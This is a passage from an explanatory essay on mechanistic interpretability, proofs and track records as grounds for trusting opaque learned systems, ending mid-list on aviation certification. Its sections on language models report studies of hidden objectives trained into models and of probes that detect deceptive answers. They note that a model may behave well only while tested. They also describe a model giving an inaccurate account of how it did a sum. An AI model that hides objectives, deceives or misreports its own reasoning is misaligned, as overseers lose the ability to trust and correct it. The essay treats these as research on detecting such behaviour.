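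People can find patterns in almost any large set of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depended on this one. Of its 512 ReLU units, 433 closely followed a formula based on a single circle. Replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Performance got much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, apparently because the rest had been interfering.

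So at least one learned function has a structure that people can write down. The description matters mainly as evidence that training can produce an orderly algorithm nobody designed. It isn't needed to show that this network adds correctly, since a computer can quickly try all 12,769 sums.

### The part that was still a black box

Nanda and colleagues worked out what enters and leaves the layer of ReLU units, but not how the units turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a similar network that adds modulo 59. A transformer's attention combines information from different positions in the input, and in this network it averages the two points on the circle. The average of points at 40° and 100° lies in the direction of 70°, half their sum, so the ReLU layer has to double the angle.

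Each unit responds most strongly to one direction and raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. A single unit does this crudely, but the units' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and together they produce nearly the right curve of scores. Yip and colleagues recognised this as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, and the exact area would give the cosine scores that the algorithm needs.

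By trying every input, Yip and colleagues found that the rectangles missed the exact area by 3% to 5%. They also wanted a bound that followed from the description without checking every input, as Taylor's theorem provides for the sine polynomial. The best bound they could prove was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, which is more than ten times the actual error. The polynomial's bound of 0.0047 is only slightly above its largest actual error, about 0.0045. They attribute the gap between their bound and the actual error to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel.

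They trained 151 such networks to test whether the explanation held more widely. In 100 of them, every unit used the same frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation requires. Among those 100, the integration error was below 10% for about four-fifths of the frequencies. The explanation therefore covers many networks trained this way, but somebody still has to check each one.

Having to analyse every network from scratch would make documenting them much harder. Researchers had named the two methods of addition "clock" (the first) and "pizza" (the one that averages), and had found both in one network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates and only the right answer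 is in every group. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The network's groups have blurred edges, so it has to add up scores for the candidates instead of ruling them out.

Transformers trained to multiply modulo a prime at first looked less orderly, because earlier researchers had reported that they used all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the clock account to these networks using discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. A network may therefore seem to have no structure until somebody describes its inputs in the right terms.

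If the modulus isn't prime, multiplication can lose information. Modulo 10, both 5 × 2 and 5 × 4 give 0, so the result doesn't tell you which number was multiplied by 5. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that no single account of the earlier kind covers a network trained on such a modulus. The researchers had to sort the numbers into classes, and found a separate clock-like pattern within each class. They studied only moduli that aren't divisible by any square number above 1, and left the rest to later work.

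### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers need a way to judge how well they understand a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest using an explanation of the network to prove that the network is accurate. A better explanation allows a shorter proof and a proven accuracy closer to the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can grade any mechanistic explanation, regardless of its source.

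Gross and colleagues took apart small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. These work mainly through attention. Each number gets a share of the attention, about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller. Given 5, 20, 3 and 21, the network gives about 77% of its attention to 21, about 23% to 20 and almost none to the others. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares, so it outputs 21.

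Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a figure. The other is a mathematical argument that the accuracy of any network of this design can't be lower than the figure the program gives for it. Since nearly all of the work is in the calculation, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. They devised 102 strategies and tried them on 151 networks. Three of them show the pattern:

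| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside: it tries all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into three pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| How attention depends on the size of the numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on a theorem that a network of this design must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. The third uses nearly all of what the researchers knew about the mechanism, but it approximates more and so proves less. Other strategies, which need less additional computation as the network gets larger, could guarantee only about 30% accuracy.

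Proofs of the same kind gave the tightest bounds for networks whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the numbers, which supports the idea that a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound.

The main obstacle was noise. The pattern that links attention to size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, and the researchers found no structure in what remains. This noise does little harm when the network runs. But the pattern comes from multiplying four tables of weights, each with its own noise. Unless the researchers know how the noise from the four tables combines, they have to assume in the proof that it combines in the worst possible way.

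Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 numbers, each too high or too low by 0.001. If the direction of each error is random, the total will typically be wrong by about 0.1, but a proof that can't assume randomness has to allow for an error of 10. Similarly, when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four tables separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs of this kind will be even harder for networks with many layers. The networks they studied had only one layer and no ReLU units.

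### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to get around the problem by giving up the guarantee and calculating what the noise typically does. According to its post *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around the goal of learning more about a network's outputs from its weights than from random sampling.

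The description is easy to recover for a single ReLU unit. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running the unit on random inputs would take about 340,000 inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.001.

After a layer of ReLUs, however, the values no longer follow a bell curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) deal with this by carrying a summary of the values through the network. The summary contains the average of each unit and a measure of how each pair of units varies together. More detailed versions add higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The algorithm uses the weights to update the summary at every layer, without running the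 network on any input, and obtains the average output from the final summary.

The researchers tested this on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each. Their best algorithms beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for networks with polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error, sampling requires computation that grows with the square of the number of units in a layer, while their method requires computation that grows only in proportion to that number.

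The advantage was greater for rare events. The summary gives a direct estimate of the far end of the distribution, so nobody has to wait for a rare event to turn up in a sample. If this worked for real systems, it could help with failure rates that are too low for testers to measure.

So far the method works for untrained networks with random weights, on inputs that follow a bell curve. Training may create the kind of complex dependence between units that the method's summary leaves out. The method gets worse faster than sampling does as the number of layers grows. It also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games or simulations but not for the questions people ask a chatbot.

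ARC's wider hope rests on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes this as the idea that anything people can estimate by random sampling should be at least as easy to estimate with a method that exploits the network's structure. The talk presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

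*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's eventual plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The plan includes a mathematically defined function that scores how good outcomes are, so the specification problem returns, because somebody would have to define a catastrophe precisely enough to calculate with. Even a successful estimate would not amount to documentation, since its error would have no proven limit and the summary consists of large tables of numbers that don't explain to a reader how the network works.

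### Features and circuits in large models

Single units are rarely a good starting point for analysing a large language model. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more concepts than it has units. For instance, two units can represent three concepts as directions 120° apart. This works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

Researchers try to separate such concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the model. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions d₁, …, dₘ, called features, and finds amounts f₁, …, fₘ that make this total as small as possible:

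‖x − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖² + λ · (|f₁| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term measures how badly the features reproduce the activity. The second penalises using many features at once, so most of the amounts are 0 for any given text. Researchers then look at texts that activate a feature strongly and name it, for example "Texas" or "errors in program code". The name is a hypothesis, which they can test by turning the feature up or down and watching how the model's output changes.

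By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists known problems including features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last problem matters most for documentation because if two runs on the same model give different lists of parts, at least some of those parts may come from the method rather than the model.

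A list of features also leaves out how they affect each other. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method called circuit tracing, which is meant to show these effects. They trained a replacement for parts of a language model, built from features instead of ordinary units, and traced which features influenced which others in producing one particular answer. Then they changed some of the features in the original model to check whether its answer changed as they expected from the tracing.

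One example was the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tracing revealed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. The diagram therefore contained information that was missing from the model's own account.

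Anthropic's researchers reported that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams each explained only part of what happened on a single prompt. They also took the pattern of attention as given, which is often a large part of what people want to know. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each diagram contains some influence that nobody can attribute to any feature.

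In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in which nearly every weight had to be zero, so each unit was connected to only a few others. They could then cut a network down to the parts needed for one simple task, such as ending a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit for the quotation-mark task was short enough to follow by hand. One unit detected a quotation mark, a second recorded which kind it was, and an attention step later copied the kind from the opening mark to the end of the text.

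Circuits in these models were much smaller than in ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. But the models needed far more computing power to reach the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger ones readable. Earlier designs for readable language models have a similar drawback. This approach also produces a new model rather than explaining the ones people already use, though a readable small model may suggest what to look for in a large one.

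### Is there a short description to find?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They think it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp, because people usually can't reduce the workings of a complex system to a few simple parts. They would rather start with broad patterns of activity across a model than build up from its smallest pieces.

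The modular addition network illustrates their concern. Its more than 200,000 weights could be reduced to a description with five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry because addition has a short rule. Nobody has a short rule for recognising a sparrow. A language model can also state a huge number of unrelated facts, and a description that predicted its answers would have to be long because it would have to contain them all, including the ones the model gets wrong.

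But a description doesn't have to be short if engineers can check it in pieces. The description of a phone's operating system is also far too long for anyone to hold in mind, but programmers can work on one part at a time. Boiten complained that networks don't divide up like this. The number sorter and the quotation-mark circuit do divide into parts with recognisable jobs, but researchers chose those tasks for their simplicity. In large models, the features researchers find depend partly on the method, and the three-quarters of prompts that circuit tracing didn't explain may include the ones that matter most. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether a large model has parts people could check separately.

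Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe how Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a practical goal and use whatever method serves it. Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked out the modular addition algorithm, leads the DeepMind team.

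Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. Several studies compared them with linear probes, which are much simpler detectors. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum of a model's internal activity and is fitted to labelled examples of one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Seth and Sankarapu report that autoencoders did worse than probes on practical tasks, and in one study no better than random baselines. A probe can be very useful, but it is itself a small learned function, and it shows that some information is present in the model without showing how the model uses it.

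### What partial knowledge is good for

Partial knowledge of a network can still improve testing. Pomerleau's self-steering Humvee would have been safer if somebody had known beforehand that its network followed the grass at the roadside. That fact alone doesn't describe the network, but it would have given him a reason to test the Humvee on a bridge, where there is no grass at the roadside.

Nanda and colleagues had to take the finished addition network apart to find its five frequencies before they could track how much it relied on them during training. The trigonometric method had formed steadily from about the 1,400th pass through the data to the 9,400th. Scores on unseen sums hardly changed over that period, so a tester would have concluded that the network was only memorising.

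Seth and Sankarapu cite two results from language models. In one experiment, teams tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The teams with interpretability tools did better than a team without them. But that team also had no access to the training data, which may have helped the other teams more than the tools did.

In the other, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in several test scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. How close this comes to a solution depends on how common deception is. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. It would still be valuable for choosing which answers a person should read. More tests of the same kind can't show whether it would catch forms of deception unlike those in its examples.

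Seth and Sankarapu think that behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective, since a model may behave well only while being tested, so they also want evidence from inside the model. But they accept that mechanistic interpretability isn't mature enough to settle the matter by itself, and Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence.

### When a description becomes documentation

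Like a post hoc explanation, a partial description can give a tester a useful hint. But users of a documented model need to know how far the model can depart from its description on inputs nobody has tried.

Suppose a researcher took apart the network that had learned sine and found that it was roughly computing the sine polynomial. This discovery would suggest that the network shouldn't be used at 2π. But the researcher would have judged the match only from the points where they had compared the two. The discovery would count as documentation only once somebody had proved a limit on the difference between the network and the polynomial throughout the range.

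Gross and colleagues have such a limit for their number sorters. The guarantee that a sorter is right on at least 95.3% of all possible sequences doesn't depend on a sample, although it doesn't identify the sequences on which the sorter fails. Yip and colleagues have a limit for a single layer of an addition network, but it is too loose by more than a factor of ten. For large language models, researchers can name features and trace some of the steps behind particular answers, but nobody has used these findings to derive a useful limit on how a model will behave across the inputs it receives in ordinary use.

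## When is a track record enough to justify trust?

Passengers in a driverless taxi rely on learned functions that nobody can describe in this way. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer serious crashes than people would have had over the same distance. Getting into one because of that record seems reasonable. If it is, analysing a documented structure isn't the only way to justify relying on a system, and Parnas and Boiten ask for too much when they want its makers to know how it will behave on every input.

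### Believing a result without following the steps

Philosophers have argued about a similar question for computer simulations. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all this. A large climate simulation is essentially opaque to humans, even if its code is public, because nobody could live long enough to check every step.

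Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for Trust* that if people may believe only what they can check in this way, a programmer who knows her computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but scientists would have no right to believe most of their simulations. Durán and Formanek think scientists may believe these simulations and that the requirement is wrong.

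Their alternative is computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For simulations, the principle is:

If S believes p because of the output of m, and m is a reliable simulation, then S is justified in believing p.

Here S is a person and p is a claim such as "the Arctic will get warmer". S doesn't have to understand m's calculation. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from it is a reason to expect another tomorrow, unlike a lucky good cup from a bad machine.

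In Goldman's theory, a person can be justified in believing a method's results without knowing that the method is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too permissive for science, so they add that a researcher who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and that the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the random numbers it uses have a hidden pattern, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of methods ends.

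*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that everyone responsible for a computer system can't simply assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Even if reliability can justify a belief, somebody still has to establish that reliability, and for a learned function that usually means examining tests and records of use.

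### Evidence that a system is reliable

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for simulations:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they agree.
- The history of successes and failures with the same methods.
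- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

They regard verification and validation as the strongest of these, but verification is much less useful for a learned function. Engineers can check a physics-based weather program against the equations it is supposed to solve. A network trained on examples has no such equations, so engineers can check that the computer multiplies the weights correctly but not that the weights are right. Robustness analysis can also fail here, because different models can learn the same mistake from the same data. For example, two quite different programs wrongly learned from hospital records that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

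*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and how well a system performs when the domain changes. The second is whether the system's design draws on sound scientific concepts and expertise. The third is what happens when other people test the system, try to replicate its results and argue about them. Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", since it is a tendency to be right in cases that haven't come up yet.

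One of Durán's examples is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used over 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and trained it again, it did no better than guessing, so the two sets of photos evidently did differ. But that difference needn't have anything to do with crime. Criminality depends on laws, policing and social conditions, and Durán thinks no score on these photos could justify calling a stranger a criminal because of his face.

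The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that when people can't learn about the world from a model, the reason is usually weak evidence for a link between the model and its subject, not the model's opacity. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so an opaque network that classifies moles can add to what they know. Nobody has comparable evidence that faces are related to crime.

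Sullivan's point about understanding also applies to trust, because a track record is more likely to continue if there is a known reason for the pattern behind it. But the link between moles and cancer doesn't show what a particular network uses. The network might respond to the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles, and it would then do badly in a clinic that doesn't use rulers. People still have to test whether the network depends on the link between moles and cancer.

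A system can also have a good record in one place but not in another. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its success in the United States, some of which was reportedly exaggerated, didn't carry over to South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Hospitals there couldn't rely on the American record, although the disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

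### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that doctors already rely on track records. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps. In both cases, doctors had better evidence that the drug worked than for any explanation of how it worked.

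London also thinks explanations have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory about how the disease came back, until clinical trials showed it was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which were supposed to protect them. They developed more lung cancer and died more often than people who didn't take the supplements, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

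London agrees with Parnas about bridges, because structural engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate the load a bridge will bear and explain their decisions. Knowledge of disease is much less complete, and about half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, even though there was a theory of why each should work. London therefore thinks that careful testing matters more than explanation in medicine, and that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models will lead to deaths.

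Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between an opaque AI surgeon and a human surgeon with a lower cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he also points out that people can't explain how they recognise a handwritten number.

Hinton's question is persuasive because it takes the cure rates as given. Suppose the AI surgeon has cured 90 of 100 patients and the human surgeon 80 of 100. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The two groups of patients may also have differed. If both surgeons cure 95% of early cancers and 65% of late ones, they are equally good. But if five-sixths of the AI surgeon's patients have early cancers and only half of the human surgeon's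 do, the AI surgeon will still cure 90% overall and the human surgeon 80%. A trial that assigns patients to surgeons at random would deal with this problem, and with enough patients it would deal with chance too.

If a good trial favoured the AI surgeon, refusing it because it is opaque would be hard to defend, since human surgeons can't fully explain their skill either. But people have long experience of how human surgeons fail, and a network may fail in ways nobody expects, such as mistaking black and yellow stripes for a school bus.

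*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that, judged only by outcomes, opaque AI is much like other gaps in medical knowledge, but notes that it leaves patients without answers to their questions or reasons for their treatment. Some of London's critics add that a doctor may ignore or misuse a correct prediction if she can't tell what it is based on. A less accurate system that doctors understand could then leave patients healthier. This is a reason to measure patients' health in a trial instead of the system's accuracy, as London also recommends.

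### How far a model is like a drug

The trials that justified using drugs like lithium tested a fixed substance. A pill made next year will contain the same molecule, and if the manufacturer changes the molecule, the old results no longer apply. Developers can change a learned function overnight without changing its name. If they freeze it, though, it is even more uniform than a drug, because every copy has the same weights.

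Drugs also have fairly stable inputs, since human bodies change slowly. If the target does change, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, the drug's record goes out of date even though the drug is the same. This problem is more common with learned functions. For example, fraudsters may learn which behaviour a bank's network flags and change what they do.

Trial patients are never exactly like the patients in a clinic, as London acknowledges. Doctors can use what they know about the body to judge whether a result carries over to somebody older or sicker. But they have little basis for judging whether a network's results will carry over to a new scanner, so they have to test the network again.

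London's rules for AI in medicine allow for much of this. He would approve a system only for the tasks it has been tested on, look for the conditions under which it fails, compare it with current care in trials and keep checking it in use. These rules fit a network that looks for eye disease in photographs, but they are much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because people use it for thousands of tasks, many of which nobody has tested.

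### When people ask for the wrong thing

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks that calls for interpretability often confuse a means with an end. People want interpretability because they want justified decisions or protection from discrimination, and they can often get these more directly. If a bank's customers suspect that its model discriminates against women, an auditor can compare how often the model rejects men and women who would have repaid their loans. The auditor can do this without understanding the model, and understanding it might not answer the question. But it is difficult to know whether people who never got a loan would have repaid one.

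London takes a similar view of the asthma error. He says the model was right about who would die under normal hospital care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. Someone who thought carefully about what the data could show would have suspected this without reading the model.

But the researchers found the problem by reading rules. A trial in which doctors followed the model might also have exposed it, but only if the trial included enough patients with asthma, and only after doctors had sent some of them home. Krishnan and London are right that interpretability isn't always necessary, but where it is available, it can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt, which a record of outcomes can't do.

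### What 220 million miles can show

Waymo's crash record is among the best available for any opaque system whose mistakes can kill. The company publishes its crashes and mileage and compares them with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. These are the totals for all of its driverless miles to March 2026:

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
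|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from a simple calculation on the crash counts. They allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact. Even at the low end, the reductions are very large. An earlier study by Waymo staff, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

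Uncertainty about the human crash rate is harder to quantify. People fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this when it compares all injury crashes but not when it compares serious ones, so its cars probably look slightly worse than they are in the second comparison. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

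The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether the taxis make its streets safer, but it doesn't tell a passenger whether a Waymo is safer than a sober, careful driver. Waymo says that this would be a valuable comparison but that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of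 human drivers, but its cars had driven little there.

IIHS found a fairly small reduction in San Francisco, but in Waymo's own analysis the reduction there is one of the largest, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses count different crashes and calculate the human rate differently, so they don't contradict each other. But the size of the advantage depends on the comparison. In Waymo's data, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while the rate for Waymo's cars is only slightly higher.

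The record shows much less about deaths. Waymo's comparison counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes. Human drivers would have had only about two fatal crashes in this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had none, the distance would be shorter than the roughly 300 million miles needed to show that they are no worse.

It is still reasonable to expect fewer deaths, since most of what makes a crash deadly also makes serious injury likely. But this is an inference from serious-injury crashes to fatal ones, and it would fail if the cars had a rare fault that nearly always killed someone.

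### What an update does to the record

Waymo's cars drove their 220 million miles over several years, and the company kept changing the software during that time. Versions no longer on the road drove most of those miles. Passengers can apply the record to the current version only if they have reason to think it is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

New crash data are slow to show whether a software update has made the cars more dangerous. When Waymo published its previous safety data, covering about 170 million miles, its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 17 million a month. If a software update tripled their rate of serious crashes, the company would expect about 0.7 of them in the first month, with a roughly even chance of seeing none. Adding that month to the old record would hide the change almost completely, because the total would still show a reduction of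 more than 90%.

Less serious crashes provide an earlier warning. At its present rate, Waymo can expect about 12 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled that rate, the increase to about 25 would be hard to miss. A company can also give the update to a few cars first and compare them with the rest of the fleet, though a small group will take longer to have enough crashes for a comparison.

Waymo's results have stayed similar from one update to the next, which is mildly reassuring. At 170 million miles, the company reported 92% fewer serious crashes, 83% fewer with an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any injury, all close to the latest figures. This suggests that its way of developing and checking software has worked so far. In computational reliabilism's terms, the process that produces the versions has a track record too. Passengers then depend on Waymo continuing to work the same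 way, which they can't check from crash figures.

### Conditions for relying on a record

A track record justifies the most trust when the system stays the same. A hospital can insist on a frozen version of a network and repeat its tests before accepting a new one. A company that rents a language model over the internet may not have that control, and months of good answers justify less trust if the supplier can replace the model without notice.

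The inputs also have to stay similar. Waymo keeps adding cities, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that the latest analysis includes Atlanta for the first time. The cars had driven only 5.4 million miles there, but their injury rate was 86% below that of human drivers, so the record seems to carry over to a new city. It doesn't yet cover snow, because none of the cities in the analysis gets much of it. Likewise, a learned model's record on ordinary weather is a poor guide to how well it will forecast a record-breaking heatwave.

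People also have to find out when the system is wrong. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather a few days later, and a car crash is hard to overlook. But a missed tumour may stay hidden for years, and the hospital may never connect it with the network that cleared the scan. In such cases a clean record may mean only that nobody has checked. Even for cars, IIHS thinks the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

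The last condition concerns how much harm one failure can do. Humphreys objected to reliabilism because some mistakes are too rare to affect a success rate but too serious to accept. Suppose the police use a face-recognition program that is right in 99.9% of searches. In 100,000 searches, it will point to the wrong person about 100 times, and its high success rate doesn't help an innocent suspect. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection, but a high success rate doesn't settle how the police should use the program. They can limit the harm by treating a match only as a reason to look for other evidence.

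Mistakes can also occur together. If one human driver misreads a new road sign, most others will probably read it correctly, but a fleet of cars with the same software may all misread it on the same day. The crashes in Waymo's record happened a few at a time, so they don't show how bad such a day could be. When an error could kill thousands of people at once, a track record would reveal it only after the disaster, so Parnas's demand to know in advance is much more reasonable.

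When one mistake does little damage, people can start using an opaque system before it has a long track record and build that record safely. For example, a hospital could use a network only to pick out scans for a second look after a radiologist has cleared them. If the network misses a tumour, the patient is no worse off than without it. False alarms will take up radiologists' time, and the hospital can count them from the first day.

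## What do certifiers, regulators and auditors accept as evidence?

Waymo could build up a crash record on public roads because each mistake did limited damage. An aviation authority can't let an airline test a new autopilot's safety on passengers, so it needs other evidence before the first flight. Medical regulators, bank supervisors and auditors of AI companies face similar problems and have settled on different kinds of evidence.

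### Why weights fail the usual aviation check

Under DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, developers of the more critical programs must connect each line of code to a requirement. One requirement might be that the crew gets a warning if the aircraft is about to land with its wheels up. Developers break this into smaller requirements, such as reading the altitude correctly, then write and test code for each. If a line of code doesn't trace back to any requirement, they must justify it or remove it, because it might do something nobody asked for.

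The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D covers software whose failure would have only minor effects.

Nobody can trace a particular weight in a trained network to the requirement it serves, or remove the weights that serve none. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine what a learned component does, whereas ordinary software follows instructions. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer object, as Boiten does, to measuring test coverage in a network, because a single test can reach 100%.

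### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. It covers the work that developers do to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the resulting network meets its requirements and copes with new or slightly disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what this involves:

1. Developers state what the system is for and the conditions in which it must work, called its operational domain.
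2. They write requirements for the data, which must be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of that domain, and check the data against them.
3. They train the network and keep records that connect the final version to its data and training run.
4. They test it on separate data against performance targets.
5. They freeze it, move it to the aircraft's computer and show that the move hasn't made it worse.

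The data set serves as part of the specification. Nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like in a camera image, but engineers can require a certain number of labelled images for every combination of light, weather and angle of approach. If the people labelling the images repeatedly mark a taxiway as a runway, the network may learn exactly what the data specify and still be wrong, so checking labels is as important as checking requirements.

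EASA also wants developers to put a number on how well the network will do with new inputs, called a generalisation bound. The simplest bound of this kind comes from independent test cases. If the network fails on a share e of n cases, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If 2% of 10,000 tests fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.2%. Like the 3/n rule for when no tests fail, this limit applies to the average failure rate over inputs from the same source as the tests.

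EASA doesn't require an analysable model. Engineers and pilots must get explanations suited to their work, but where nobody can fully understand the network's logic, EASA expects extra safety measures. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept no learned components at the most critical levels, A and B, and elsewhere only networks that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service.

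Requirements may be lighter for software tools. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. This is close to Parnas's condition for accepting heuristics, since the verification catches any bad guess.

### What the FAA wants to know about the finished network

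European and American standards bodies are jointly writing an industry standard for learning assurance, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on how developers produce a network and too little on the network they deliver. It wants evidence about six characteristics:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
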